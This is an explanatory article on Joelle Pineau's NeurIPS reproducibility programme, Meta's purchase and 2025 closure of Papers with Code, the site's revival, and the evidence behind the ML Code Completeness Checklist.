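# Joelle Pineau, Meta's acquisition of Papers with Code, and the norm of releasing research code

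## What was Papers with Code, and what happened to it under Meta?

Papers with Code was a free website that matched machine-learning papers with the code for their experiments. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in July 2018. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, bought the company behind the site in December 2019. Under Facebook's ownership, the site became the place where researchers checked whether a paper came with code and which method had the best published score on a given test. Meta closed the site in July 2025.

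Facebook bought Papers with Code during a push to make machine-learning research easier to check. Joelle Pineau, a McGill University professor who also helped run Facebook's research laboratory, had just led a reproducibility programme at the 2019 Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS), one of the field's leading annual meetings. In April 2020, after the purchase, the Papers with Code team published a five-item checklist for research code, and NeurIPS adopted it.

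OpenUM's *Joelle Pineau*, a biography from when Meta's AI laboratory still had Facebook in its name, lists Pineau as associate professor and William Dawson Scholar in McGill's School of Computer Science, and as co-director of the Reasoning and Learning Lab there. She was also co-managing director of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a title that Meta AI's *Joelle Pineau* page also gives. She has since left for Cohere, another AI company, where she is Chief AI Officer according to the *Joelle Pineau* profile from Mila, the Quebec AI institute to which she belongs.

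Reproducibility here means getting results similar to a paper's by using the same code and data. Suppose a paper reports that a new image classifier beats its rivals by two percentage points. The text will describe the model's design, but it may well leave out how the researchers cropped the images, when they stopped training, or how many random starting points they tried before reporting the best one. Any of these could account for the two points. Readers who have the code can check these details. Otherwise, they have to rebuild the method from the text, and if their version scores lower, they have no good way to tell whether the paper was wrong or they made a mistake in rebuilding it.

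Code is not always enough to reproduce research, either. Much other work now builds on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. *Position* (2026), a study of papers that five top conferences accepted between 2021 and 2025, notes that the makers of these models often publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) without the training code and data. Outsiders can then run the model but cannot repeat the training.

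### How the site worked

Papers with Code matched research papers with their code. The code for a paper usually sits in a repository, an online folder on the hosting site GitHub, and in 2018 nothing reliably connected the two. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) describes finding a baseline as guessing keywords on GitHub and hoping that the authors had released something. CodeSOTA is competing for the site's old users, which gives it a reason to tell the story warmly, but the complaint is a familiar one. Papers with Code put a button next to the paper that linked to its code. It also linked to implementations by other people, so one paper could have several repositories.

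The second half of the site was its leaderboards, tables that each ranked published results on one benchmark. Each table covered one task, dataset and metric, such as image classification, the ImageNet collection of photographs, and the share of pictures that a model labels correctly. Anyone could add a row, which is a large part of why the site grew so quickly. But it also meant that the tables held scores as papers reported them, and two papers could use the same dataset name for slightly different tests. Coursera, in a guide to the site's successors, describes a replacement called Wizwand whose developers rebuilt their comparison engine to address this problem.

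Stojnic and Taylor's company had a partial answer to this in its other product, sotabench, which could check the results authors claimed on a leaderboard by running their code. A researcher connected a GitHub repository, and the service ran the model on standard benchmarks. *Why Did Facebook Acquire Another AI Startup (Atlas ML)?*, a note by the analyst Natalia Modjeska for Info-Tech Research Group, describes sotabench as a twin of Papers with Code: a developer could find someone's code through one site, modify it, and test the result on the other.

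Users edited the entries on Papers with Code, as on a wiki. The content had a CC-BY-SA licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse it if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. The team also published the whole database for download. According to the project's description, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the database came as five files (papers with abstracts, links between papers and code, evaluation tables, methods, and datasets), which were to be updated daily. In 2025, what people could save depended on these files.

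At the time of the sale, the site held more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. CodeSOTA reports that at its peak it had 79,817 papers, 9,327 benchmarks and 5,628 datasets, though elsewhere it gives the first figure as the number of links between papers and code. Even if these figures are only roughly right, the number of leaderboards grew about sixfold under Facebook's ownership, which suggests that the company did not simply leave the site alone. In October 2020 arXiv, the server where most machine-learning papers first appear, added a "Code" tab to its paper pages through an integration with the site.

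### The purchase

Facebook bought Deeptide Ltd, a British start-up trading as Atlas ML. Entrepreneur First, an accelerator that includes the start-up among its companies, lists Stojnic as chief executive and Taylor as chief technology officer, and says the sale came 18 months after the launch. According to a company filing, Facebook became the majority owner on 13 December 2019. The deal database MergerLinks also lists the deal as a completed purchase of a majority stake.

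Almost nobody noticed. Stojnic wrote a blog post in December, and the press caught up only when TechCrunch found the story the following February.

Neither side disclosed the price, and the $40 million figure that circulates for the deal is speculation. According to International Business Times, Facebook had recently taken 75% of another British start-up, Scape Technologies, for an estimated $40 million, and TechCrunch's sources thought the Atlas ML price might be roughly in line with that. Modjeska then reported the figure as what Facebook "paid" and compared it with the $7.5 billion Microsoft paid for GitHub.

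The parties' reasons on record come from Stojnic. In the passages that International Business Times quotes, he wrote that joining Facebook AI would "further accelerate our growth", praised the company as an advocate of reproducibility and open access, and spoke of a "strong strategic alignment". Founders often make such statements after selling their company, but his statement that Facebook habitually published code with its research was a factual claim, and it gave Facebook a motive unrelated to products.

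Outside analysts suggested less flattering motives. International Business Times attributed the deal to a search for British AI talent. Modjeska said the purchase puzzled her and, without inside information, offered three guesses: automated benchmarking would speed up Facebook's own product development, the site's users were potential recruits, and Facebook would control access to the world's AI code. The recruitment guess is plausible. The guess about control is weak as she stated it, because the code stayed on GitHub and the licence let anyone copy the data. Facebook did control the index, the servers and the web address.

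The founders' promise mattered for that reason. TIB, a German national library for science and technology, quotes it in a post that also appears on home.social's *#papers-with-code* page. The founders said the site would "remain a neutral, open and free resource" and that its services would not change. Stojnic also committed to its independence and to supporting all software frameworks, not just Facebook's. But a promise in a blog post does not oblige an owner to keep paying for servers, and the quoted promise did not include a budget, a board or an end date.

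### An insider's account

In June 2026, a Hacker News user called jeffreysmith wrote that he "was the guy who acquired" Papers with Code and that he managed its team after they joined Facebook. He was commenting in *Reviving Papers with Code*, a thread opened by nielz_r. He credited Stojnic and Taylor with bringing structure and reproducibility to a field that had been "frustratingly inefficient". He also wrote that it was "super sad" to see his former employer abandon the original mission and "let the original community resource rot".

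The Hacker News account probably belongs to the Jeff Smith who worked at Meta. Meta AI's *Jeff Smith* page describes a research engineering manager in FAIR, based in New York, whose work covered deep-learning software and reproducibility. The same handle appears on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The *Jeff Smith* profile there links to a single paper, a 2020 one on PyTorch, Facebook's widely used machine-learning library, and Meta's page lists that paper too. However, a different person could have registered the handle on Hacker News.

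There is good evidence that he held the post, but his part in the purchase rests on his word, since Meta's page doesn't mention the deal. A research engineering manager whose job included reproducibility is the sort of person who would spot a small team like this one and bring it in, but "acquired" could mean anything from proposing the idea to negotiating the terms, and a purchase normally needs approval from more senior people. He doesn't mention Pineau, who was co-leading his laboratory when the deal went through, so she may have championed the purchase, approved it with little scrutiny, or had little to do with it.

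He is a better witness to the neglect, because he worked at the company and the admission doesn't make him look good. But he gives no dates or reason for it, so it is hard to tell from his comment when the neglect began or whether he was still at the company then.

### The closure

Papers with Code shut down in late July 2025, though accounts differ slightly on the date. CodeSOTA dates the shutdown to 24–25 July, when users encountered "Bad Gateway" errors and garbled text, and their questions on GitHub went unanswered. Coursera gives 24 July, but it took the date from CodeSOTA, so it is not an independent source. On a forum for computer scientists, cqsyf's post *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub* recorded that the site's address had begun redirecting to the team's GitHub page on 26 July. The post quotes a researcher who wanted to look up some code that morning and thought he had mistyped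 the address. The address later redirected to Trending Papers, a page on Hugging Face, and still did in April 2026.

TIB wrote on home.social that the site went offline "without prior notice", and the forum post also reports finding no official notice. The open items listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / paperswithcode/paperswithcode issues and pull requests* include "Bring back the website", two offers to build a replacement, a request that the team at least mark the project as inactive, and spam about gambling invitations and cryptocurrency wallets. All of them were still open months later.

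Hugging Face did make an official statement. According to Coursera, Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief technology officer, announced on 25 July that the company was working with Meta on a successor. TIB's post says Hugging Face made its announcement on LinkedIn about a month after the site vanished. These may be two different announcements, or the site may have been failing for weeks before it disappeared. Coursera's account is secondhand, but it is more useful because it names the executive and gives an exact date.

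None of these accounts quotes Meta on why it closed the site. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), a paper on checking research code, draws the general lesson that infrastructure with a rich backer can disappear once its upkeep no longer matches the host's priorities. The paper cites no document from Meta to support this interpretation, but it fits with what jeffreysmith wrote. The most likely explanation is that Meta lost interest, though this is an inference.

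The raw records largely survived, because the licence and the daily files had made copying easy. The same paper counts historical benchmark tables and links to independent implementations among the information that nobody can fully recover, but that seems too strong, given what was in the downloads. The GitHub copy of the database, last updated on 8 September 2025, is still public and includes both evaluation tables and links between papers and code. A Hugging Face user made a second archive; according to christopher's *README*, its files date from the end of July. TIB's own research database, the Open Research Knowledge Graph, had imported benchmarks from the site in 2021. The searchable site and the steady supply of new entries from users did not survive, so the archives immediately began to go out of date.

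Trending Papers was a poor substitute for the leaderboards. Hugging Face had some leaderboards of its own, but they ranked models that users could load from its platform, while Papers with Code had accepted results from any paper, regardless of who hosted the model. As TIB noted in its post, Hugging Face's leaderboards left out a lot of research whose authors report scores but never upload a working model.

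### The revival

In May 2026, Niels Rogge launched a fuller replacement under the old name and at an almost identical web address. Rogge is a member of Hugging Face's open-source team and had posted in the Hacker News thread as nielz_r. A week after the launch, Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, counted about 3,000 benchmark results, a small number compared with an archive of more than 9,000 whole leaderboards. The new site can show several metrics for one benchmark, such as a speech recogniser's error rate and speed, and it accepts papers from outside arXiv.

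The original Papers with Code relied heavily on its users to fill in tables. In the revival, AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards. In the thread, nielz_r said that for now he was checking the results himself, and that he had started with prominent papers he already knew held top scores. This approach doesn't require thousands of volunteers, but it depends heavily on one employee's time.

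By August the site was much larger, and its search engine covered more than 110,000 papers, according to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 Papers with Code 논문 11만 편의 하이브리드 검색을 만든 방법* (2026), a Korean write-up of Rogge's technical post. That figure counts searchable papers, not all of which necessarily have checked results or working code. The engine matches both keywords and meaning, so a query can find a paper that does not contain its exact words. In *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*, Rogge (2026) wrote that the aim was to make open AI research "accessible and digestible" for software agents as well as people.

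The site may soon change owners again. On 3 September 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and pledged that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". The deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

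## What did Pineau's NeurIPS programme ask of authors about code?

Papers with Code could only index code that researchers had chosen to release, and in 2018 many released none. That December, a year before Facebook bought the site, Pineau gave a talk at NeurIPS about reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Pineau (2018) reported a survey of 50 papers from that year's NeurIPS, International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

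Just 55% of the papers linked to code. Only 5% included a test for statistical significance, which checks whether the gap between two methods is larger than luck would explain. While 90% listed all the hyperparameters (settings a researcher picks before training) for the proposed method, only 60% did so for the baselines, the existing methods used for comparison. In one paper in five, the authors explained how they had picked the settings.

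To show why the missing statistics mattered, Pineau plotted two sets of five training runs that looked like results from two different algorithms. Both came from the same code with the same settings, and only the random starting points differed. In another example, she kept the best three of ten runs, which made the method seem to beat its baseline and vary less than it really did. A reader with the code could discover this kind of problem, but only by running it many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018), which Pineau co-authored, had already warned about effort wasted on results that others could not reproduce.

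In a 2019 Meta AI blog post, *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility*, Pineau described how students in her group at McGill tried to improve another laboratory's model and could not get it to work. They read papers and code, wrote to the authors, and eventually found that they needed some "creative manipulations" to get near the published results. The students had code to read and still lost a lot of time, so the story supports fuller reporting as much as code release.

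The 2018 talk included a draft checklist. NeurIPS made a version of it compulsory the next year, with Pineau and Koustuv Sinha of McGill as reproducibility co-chairs. The conference also added a code submission policy and a Reproducibility Challenge for volunteers.

### The code submission policy

The policy applied to papers that proposed a new algorithm, or a change to an existing one, and tested it in experiments. Purely theoretical papers and papers that claimed no new algorithm were exempt. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reprints the full policy, which the conference's program chairs drafted and its board approved.

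Code was "expected but not enforced", and only for accepted papers. Authors had until the camera-ready deadline, 27 October 2019, to supply it. Asking for code after acceptance spared rejected authors the work of tidying it up, and probably helped company researchers who needed permission to publish. It also meant that reviewers judged most papers without seeing code.

The exceptions were generous enough that authors could release a rewritten version of their method instead of the code that had produced their results. Readers can build on a rewrite, but if a bug in the original code inflated the scores, the rewrite may not contain it, and readers would not know why their own scores were lower.

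The released code didn't have to run, either. It could depend on a private dataset, on unusual hardware such as a robot, or on commercial software such as MATLAB, as long as the authors explained what was missing and why. A team that trained a model on hospital records, for example, could publish its training code and keep the records private. But the exception for closed software did not cover the algorithm that the authors claimed as their contribution.

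ICML had tried a softer policy a few months earlier. Its 2019 chairs, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, made code entirely optional and offered extra visibility to papers that included it. They also counted detailed pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps in near-English) as code, according to the question-and-answer page that appears with the blog post *Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory*. NeurIPS extended its own policy to papers with new datasets in 2020 but kept it voluntary.

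### The ML Reproducibility Checklist

Authors had to answer the checklist, but they did not have to supply code. They filled it in when they submitted a paper in May 2019, and again with the camera-ready version if the paper was accepted. For each question they chose yes, no or not applicable, and could add a comment. An author could answer "no" to the question about code and still submit the paper. NeurIPS therefore made authors disclose to reviewers what they had left out, and let the reviewers decide the consequences.

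The 2019 version had 17 questions. Three were about whether the paper clearly described its models and algorithms, analysed their complexity (how much time, memory or data they need), and linked to downloadable source code with a list of everything the code depends on. Another three covered theoretical claims, such as whether the paper gave a complete proof. The remaining eleven were about the results in figures and tables, including how the authors divided their data between training and testing, which hyperparameters they tried, how many runs they did, and what computers they used.

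Authors said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics in 87% of submissions, but they said the same of error bars, which show how much a result varies between runs, in only 49%. In another 36%, they marked error bars "not applicable". Only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject, so theory papers can't account for most of those answers. More likely, many people who ran experiments did not think of their results as varying, which fits Pineau's finding about significance tests.

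The checklist answers are authors' own descriptions of their papers. The organisers checked the answers about code against reviewers' reports, but listed the accuracy of the answers in general as an open question. They also kept revising the checklist. Version 2.0, McGill University's *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), replaced the question about a link to code with several about what the shared code contained.

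### The Reproducibility Challenge

The organisers relied on volunteers, many of them students, to test whether they could reproduce the published results, since the policy and the checklist did not establish this.

Pineau had coordinated the first Reproducibility Challenge in late 2017, using papers under review for ICLR 2018. Teachers of graduate courses could set it as a final project, and ICLR suited this because it posts submissions publicly during review. McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge* page told participants to think of themselves as inspectors and to report which parts of a paper they could reproduce, and how much time and computing this took, rather than give a simple pass or fail. They could use the authors' code or rebuild the method from the text, and a team without enough computing power was allowed to check just the baselines.

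According to Packt Hub, a technology news site that covered Pineau's 2018 talk, 80% of authors in that first round changed their papers after feedback from participants. The article doesn't give the number of authors or the size of the changes.

The second round, at ICLR 2019, drew 90 teams. Pineau, Sinha and colleagues counted 26 finished reports, four of which later appeared in the journal ReScience C (*ICLR Reproducibility Challenge 2019*, 2019).

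For NeurIPS 2019, the organisers limited the challenge to accepted papers. Participants from 73 institutions (63 universities and 10 industrial laboratories) claimed 173 papers, about 12% of the 1,427 accepted. Claiming a paper only meant signing up to try it, and many participants probably didn't finish, since the previous round had 90 teams but produced only 26 reports. Pineau and her co-organisers also chose not to score the reports. Most reports described in detail how closely the volunteers could reproduce a paper's methods, results and claims, and the organisers thought a single score would be too coarse a summary. The challenge therefore produced useful case studies, but no estimate of how much of NeurIPS 2019 was reproducible.

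### How much code authors released

Code became much more common in final papers. The organisers compared NeurIPS 2019 with the year before and with ICML 2019:

| Conference | Code at submission | Code in camera-ready version |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | – | under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | about 40% | 74.4% |

The ICML figure is slightly uncertain. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) gives 64% for the camera-ready versions, citing a study by the ICML chairs.

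The two columns also cover different papers, since the first includes every submission and the second only accepted papers. At ICML, 43% of accepted papers already had code at submission, so part of the apparent rise there comes from dropping the rejected papers. For NeurIPS, a chart in Pineau and Sinha's 2019 conference slides, *Machine Learning Reproducibility*, seems to follow the same 1,424 papers throughout. About 580 had code at submission and 1,042 at the end, a rise from roughly 40% to 73%, so most of the NeurIPS increase looks real. The 74.4% figure may understate compliance with the policy, because it is a share of all accepted papers, including those the policy exempted.

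The figure at submission is less certain. For 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had supplied code, at least one reviewer confirmed it was there. Those submissions were 27.7% of the total. The other authors didn't necessarily lie. A reviewer can miss a link, and some authors may have answered "yes" for code they meant to release later, a possibility Magnusson and colleagues raise about a similar checklist.

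In 5,298 reviews, the reviewer reported that the paper came with code. The reviewer looked at the code in 2,255 of these and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of the reviews where code was available. In 3,881 reviews of papers without code, the reviewer would have liked some. 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate the paper.

### Objections to the policy

Some authors cannot publish their data, such as medical or financial records. The organisers suggested that they also test their method on a public benchmark, so that outsiders have something to check. In the Meta AI post, Pineau added that they could release aggregated or artificial data. Testing on a public benchmark works well when the paper is about an algorithm, but less well when the finding is about the private data, because a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model can predict which of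 a hospital's patients will fall ill.

Researchers in industry objected that their software was proprietary or depended on company libraries. Pineau and colleagues replied with conference figures. Industry authors supplied less code than academics at submission, but most said they had provided code by the camera-ready deadline, and their papers had a higher acceptance rate than those from universities. So the policy did not drive companies away. Some of their code may have been incomplete, since Pineau's own post suggested that companies could publish partial code that people could read but not run.

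Another complaint was that hardly anyone can repeat an experiment that takes weeks on hundreds of machines, even with the code. The organisers pointed out that other groups had reproduced both AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at the board game Go, and the language model BERT within months of their release. But those were two of the most famous systems of the decade, and well-equipped groups had good reason to copy them. An ordinary paper that needs a lot of computing power is unlikely to get the same attention.

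The last objection was that shared code spreads mistakes, because everyone who runs a faulty program gets the same wrong answer, while someone who rebuilds the method from the paper might notice the error. The organisers agreed that rebuilding is valuable, but argued that checking a result is much easier with the code, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one.

There is decent evidence on both sides of this. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. The NeurIPS organisers noted that authors who trust their results may be readier to help, but a gap that large suggests that many papers leave out details readers need, some of which code can supply. But *A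 Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) argues that available code did not help researchers understand two very widely used methods, or even delayed their understanding of them. The methods are word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers, and Adam, a procedure for training neural networks.

*Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory* accepts that code helps reviewers, authors and readers, but argues that reproducibility is one value among several. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the author thinks was worth publishing even if few people could repeat the work and the code stayed private. The NeurIPS organisers took a similar position, writing that a voluntary policy was enough for the time being and that they were not necessarily aiming for 100% code submission.

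### Did the papers get better?

Submissions whose authors reported code got higher scores from reviewers. The p-value was below one in 100 million, so a link this strong would almost never appear if code and scores were unrelated. But a p-value does not measure the size of the difference, and with thousands of submissions, even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value.

The pattern also does not show that the code caused the higher scores. A group that finishes its experiments early has time to tidy its code and polish its paper. Authors may also share code more readily when they are confident in their results, and reviewers may prefer the kinds of paper that tend to come with code. Most reviewers who had code never opened it, so any direct effect would have to come largely from the minority who did, or from the good impression that a link makes. Pineau wrote in her blog post that the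 pattern needed more study before anyone drew conclusions.

Later evidence from a neighbouring field gives some reason to doubt that code alone strongly swayed reviewers. Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Reviewers rated papers with a code link 0.3 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, but acceptance rates with and without a link were nearly the same. Acceptance is a cruder measure than a score, and the field is different, but a strong effect should have been partly visible in the decisions.

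Even a proven effect on scores would not show whether the papers were better, because reviewers can disagree about the same paper. In 2014, NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate groups of reviewers, and the groups disagreed about whether to accept 25.9% of them.

Pineau and colleagues wrote that they did not have "concluding evidence" that the programme had improved the quality of the papers. They listed encouraging signs, such as a rise of nearly 40% in submissions and growing numbers of volunteers, but these mostly show that people were willing to take part. Pineau and Sinha included controlled experiments among their next steps. One design would be to show a paper's code to a random half of its reviewers and compare their judgements with those of the other half.

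## What does the ML Code Completeness Checklist ask, and what evidence supports it?

At NeurIPS 2019, an author who answered "yes" to the code question might have linked to a complete, documented project or to a single script that nobody else could run. The Papers with Code team published the ML Code Completeness Checklist on 8 April 2020 to distinguish the two. It applies to the repository rather than the paper, which Pineau's checklist covers, and anyone can count how many of its five items a repository contains. In *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020), Facebook AI presented it as building on Pineau's list.

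### The five items

Papers with Code's *Tips for Publishing Research Code* (2020), a GitHub repository, describes the checklist items most fully. It also contains the team's data and a template for authors.

The checklist starts with dependencies, the other software a program needs. Research code usually relies on many libraries, and a newer version of one can change the results or stop the program from running. In Python, the main language of machine learning, authors can list the libraries and versions in a small file, and users can then install them all with a single command. Without the file, users have to find a working combination by trial and error. The team warned that people who get stuck at this step will probably give up on the rest of the code.

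The next item is the training code, which should produce the paper's main results and include the hyperparameters and any tricks the authors used. For the image classifier that beat its rivals by two points, a reader would learn from this code how the researchers cropped the pictures and when they stopped training.

Evaluation code calculates a model's score. Some researchers run a model on several altered copies of each test picture and combine the answers, which can raise the score. Two groups can therefore get different scores from the same model. With the evaluation code, later users don't have to guess how the authors got their score.

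The fourth item, a pre-trained model, lets users adapt the model to new data or check the reported score without repeating the training. This check can confirm that the published model gets the published score, but not that the training code would produce such a model again.

Finally, the README, which GitHub shows on a repository's front page, should contain a table of results with the exact command that produces each one. Without the commands, a user who has all the scripts may still have to work out which settings produced each result in the paper.

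The checklist has no item for data, a large omission because training code is of little use without the data it was written for. It also records only whether something is present, so a repository with a broken training script can still get five ticks.

### What NeurIPS adopted

The checklist was, as Facebook AI put it, "part of the official NeurIPS 2020 code submission process", but following it was optional. Clause 7 of the NeurIPS policy for 2020 encouraged authors to submit code with "as many of the following components as possible", listed the five items and linked to the team's repository. Submitting code also remained voluntary. NeurIPS planned to measure how many of the papers under the policy came without code or data, but the policy did not provide for anyone to count how many of the five items each submission included. For the 2021 conference, Papers with Code called its advice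 both "official guidelines" and "recommended (but not mandatory)".

The checklist is hosted on GitHub, so the link to it still works even though the Papers with Code website has closed. In April 2025 the NeurIPS code guidelines linked to it for details, and the handbook from NeurIPS (2026) still does. Both documents mention only training code, evaluation code and dependencies, followed by "etc.", so authors have to click the link to see the other two items. In April 2026 the NeurIPS paper checklist, a separate form that authors must include with every submission, still recommended the Papers with Code site for information on dataset licences, nine months after the site closed.

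That form now partly overlaps with the checklist. Under its instructions, authors who share code should give the exact command and software environment needed to reproduce their results, which amounts to the dependencies and README items. But authors may answer "no", and reviewers cannot reject a paper just because it has no code, unless the code is central to the contribution.

Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), who argue for better software engineering, provide some evidence on whether authors followed the advice. They searched the top-level folders of repositories linked from conference papers. Of the ICML 2024 repositories, 95% had a README, but only 39.2% had either of the two standard Python files for listing dependencies. The dependency files had become a little more common around 2020, when the guide appeared. In 2024, however, repositories from NeurIPS papers were no more likely to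 contain them than those from ICML or ICLR.

Many researchers submit to all three conferences, so the guide could have influenced people beyond NeurIPS. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the NeurIPS recommendation had a separate effect. The 39.2% figure also makes authors' practice look somewhat worse than it is, because some list dependencies in other files, which Wolter and Veeramacheneni counted separately.

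### The evidence from GitHub stars

The team chose the checklist's items by looking at what popular research repositories had in common, giving priority to features that help reproducibility. It then tested whether repositories with more of the items had more GitHub stars, which users use to bookmark projects.

The method is in the team's script, *ML Code Completeness Checklist Analysis*. The team took a random 25% sample of the official repositories for NeurIPS 2019 papers and marked each one by hand for the five items. It then dropped 21 repositories that did not use Python, because smaller programming communities give fewer stars. That left 200. The data file is public, and recalculating the medians from it gives these results:

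| Items present | Repositories | Median stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.5 |
| One | 17 | 5 |
| Two | 41 | 15 |
| Three | 72 | 19 |
| Four | 42 | 62.5 |
| Five | 18 | 196.5 |

The median number of stars rises with each additional checklist item, and repositories with all five items have about ten times the median of those with three. Papers with Code also reported a mean of 2,664 stars for the top group, but this is much less informative because most of it comes from PyTorch (36,549 stars) and a repository that Google Research shares among many projects (7,657). Without those two, the mean drops to about 235 and the median to 152.

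If one repository with five items and one with four are picked at random, the one with five has more stars about 70% of the time. Excluding PyTorch and Google Research lowers this to 66%, but the pattern remains. The difference is moderate and based on only 18 repositories with all five items, or 16 after the exclusion.

A star does not show that someone has downloaded a repository, let alone reproduced a result. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet decided against using stars in *Position*, their study of five conferences, because some repositories with thousands of stars introduce a paper but contain no code. In the checklist team's own file, NVIDIA's Dance2Music repository had 234 stars and none of the five items. The analysis excluded it only because it was not marked as Python. Another repository, ATMC, had all five items but only 16 stars.

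A well-staffed project is likely to do well on both measures. Of the 200 repositories, 174 had training code, 152 listed dependencies and 144 had evaluation code, but only 55 had a table of results with commands and only 48 had a pre-trained model. A high score therefore usually meant that the authors had also published a model and documented their results. A large company can spare engineers for this work, and its projects also get attention because of its name. The data file does not record team size, employer or repository age, so the analysis could not separate these explanations. Age alone could matter a good deal, since PyTorch, for example, had been gaining stars for years before its NeurIPS paper.

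Popularity could also make repositories more complete, since users of a popular repository ask for missing pieces and the authors add them. According to the technology news site DevClass, the team took the correlation as a sign that complete repositories were of higher quality, but admitted that marketing and documentation might also affect popularity.

The star analysis is decent evidence that complete repositories attract more attention, which may be useful to an author deciding whether to tidy up. But because nobody tried to reproduce any results, it is very weak evidence that the five items make results easier to reproduce.

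### Does released code make results reproducible?

The best-known early figure is Raff's 63.5% success rate in reproducing papers from 1984 to 2017 without the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. Clear writing, with implementation details and informative pseudocode, was the strongest predictor of success. The study is therefore good evidence of how far a reader could get without code, but it provides little evidence of what happens when someone runs the code that authors release.

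In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues set out to reproduce 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, using the original code where they could find it. They dropped eight papers that needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers with both code and data (86%), but only five of the 15 with data alone (33%).

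The gap is large, but seven papers is a tiny sample, and a 95% confidence interval around the 86% runs from roughly 49% to 97%. Gundersen and colleagues also mention a study by Arvan, Pina and Parde, who tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data and succeeded with only 25%.

They also found that code helped even when it was badly documented, partly missing or without a clear version, which is awkward for the checklist. Poorly documented data, however, was associated with failure. If this holds more widely, conferences would gain more by persuading authors to release any code and describe their data properly than by asking for tidier repositories. But the researchers were willing to spend a week of work on a paper and write missing experiment code themselves. A student with only an afternoon may depend much more on a list of dependencies and the right command.

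Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) relied on these small numbers in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences, and estimated that 64% of the empirical papers from 2024 were reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They did not rerun any experiments. For 2024, they multiplied the 64% of papers with open code and data by 86%, and the 27% with only open data by 33%, and added the results. Those two success rates come from seven and 15 famous papers of the 2010s, respectively, so the estimate assumes that they also apply to thousands of papers from 2024. Coakley and colleagues say that they inferred the figure, and it is best to treat it as a summary of what authors shared.

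AI agents have made direct tests much cheaper. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper they picked one central result in advance and set a tolerance and a computing budget. A separate language model then graded each attempt from its logs and output files, so that an agent could not succeed by copying the number from the paper. The best agent in each group of papers managed the following:

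| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, without weights | 33 | 27% |
| Data, without code | 33 | 15% |

The order is what a supporter of the checklist would expect, since code and pre-trained models are both associated with more success. It does not prove that they caused the success, because each group contains different papers, and authors may be more willing to release everything when an experiment is simple.

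The 41% is more surprising, because Salunkhe and colleagues had checked by hand that the necessary files were available. The result is partly due to the agents. None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026, they made one attempt per paper, and failed attempts used on average just 29% of the computing budget. More capable agents would probably do better. Recent models already succeed almost every time on CORE-Bench, an older test limited to papers whose code is known to reproduce their results. That suggests that much of the remaining difficulty comes from repositories nobody has checked.

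*ReproBridge* (2026) comes closest to an experiment on the checklist's own items. The researchers had agents take a paper and its official code, get the experiments running, and save what they had learned in a package containing a configured software environment, scripts to launch the experiments, and a guide. Other agents then tried to reproduce the results. With the improved packages, the success rates of four coding agents rose by 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points, and their running costs fell by about a fifth.

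Environment setup and launch scripts are close to what the checklist means by dependencies and exact commands. This is much better evidence than the stars, since it compares the original code with an improved version and measures reproduction directly. The checklist would probably achieve less, though, because the agents that built the packages had already run the experiments and solved problems along the way, whereas an author can tick the dependencies box without testing the file on a second computer. The gains were also measured for software agents, and people may benefit more or less.

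Many repositories have more basic problems. In *Position*, Hicsonmez and his co-authors report that they could download 2,621 linked repositories for NeurIPS 2024, and that a language model found training or test code in 2,056 of them. Some of the others contained only a short README. Some repositories from the five conferences still read "code coming soon" after a year or more.

A list that only records which files are present can't show whether a training script has the right settings. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 7,553 complaints about reproduction that users had posted on GitHub about 1,149 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. In each group of papers, between 52% and 59% of the complaints were about a "silent wrong setup", in which the experiment is set up incorrectly but the user sees no error message. The figures can't show how often released code fails, because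 every paper in the study had at least one complaint.

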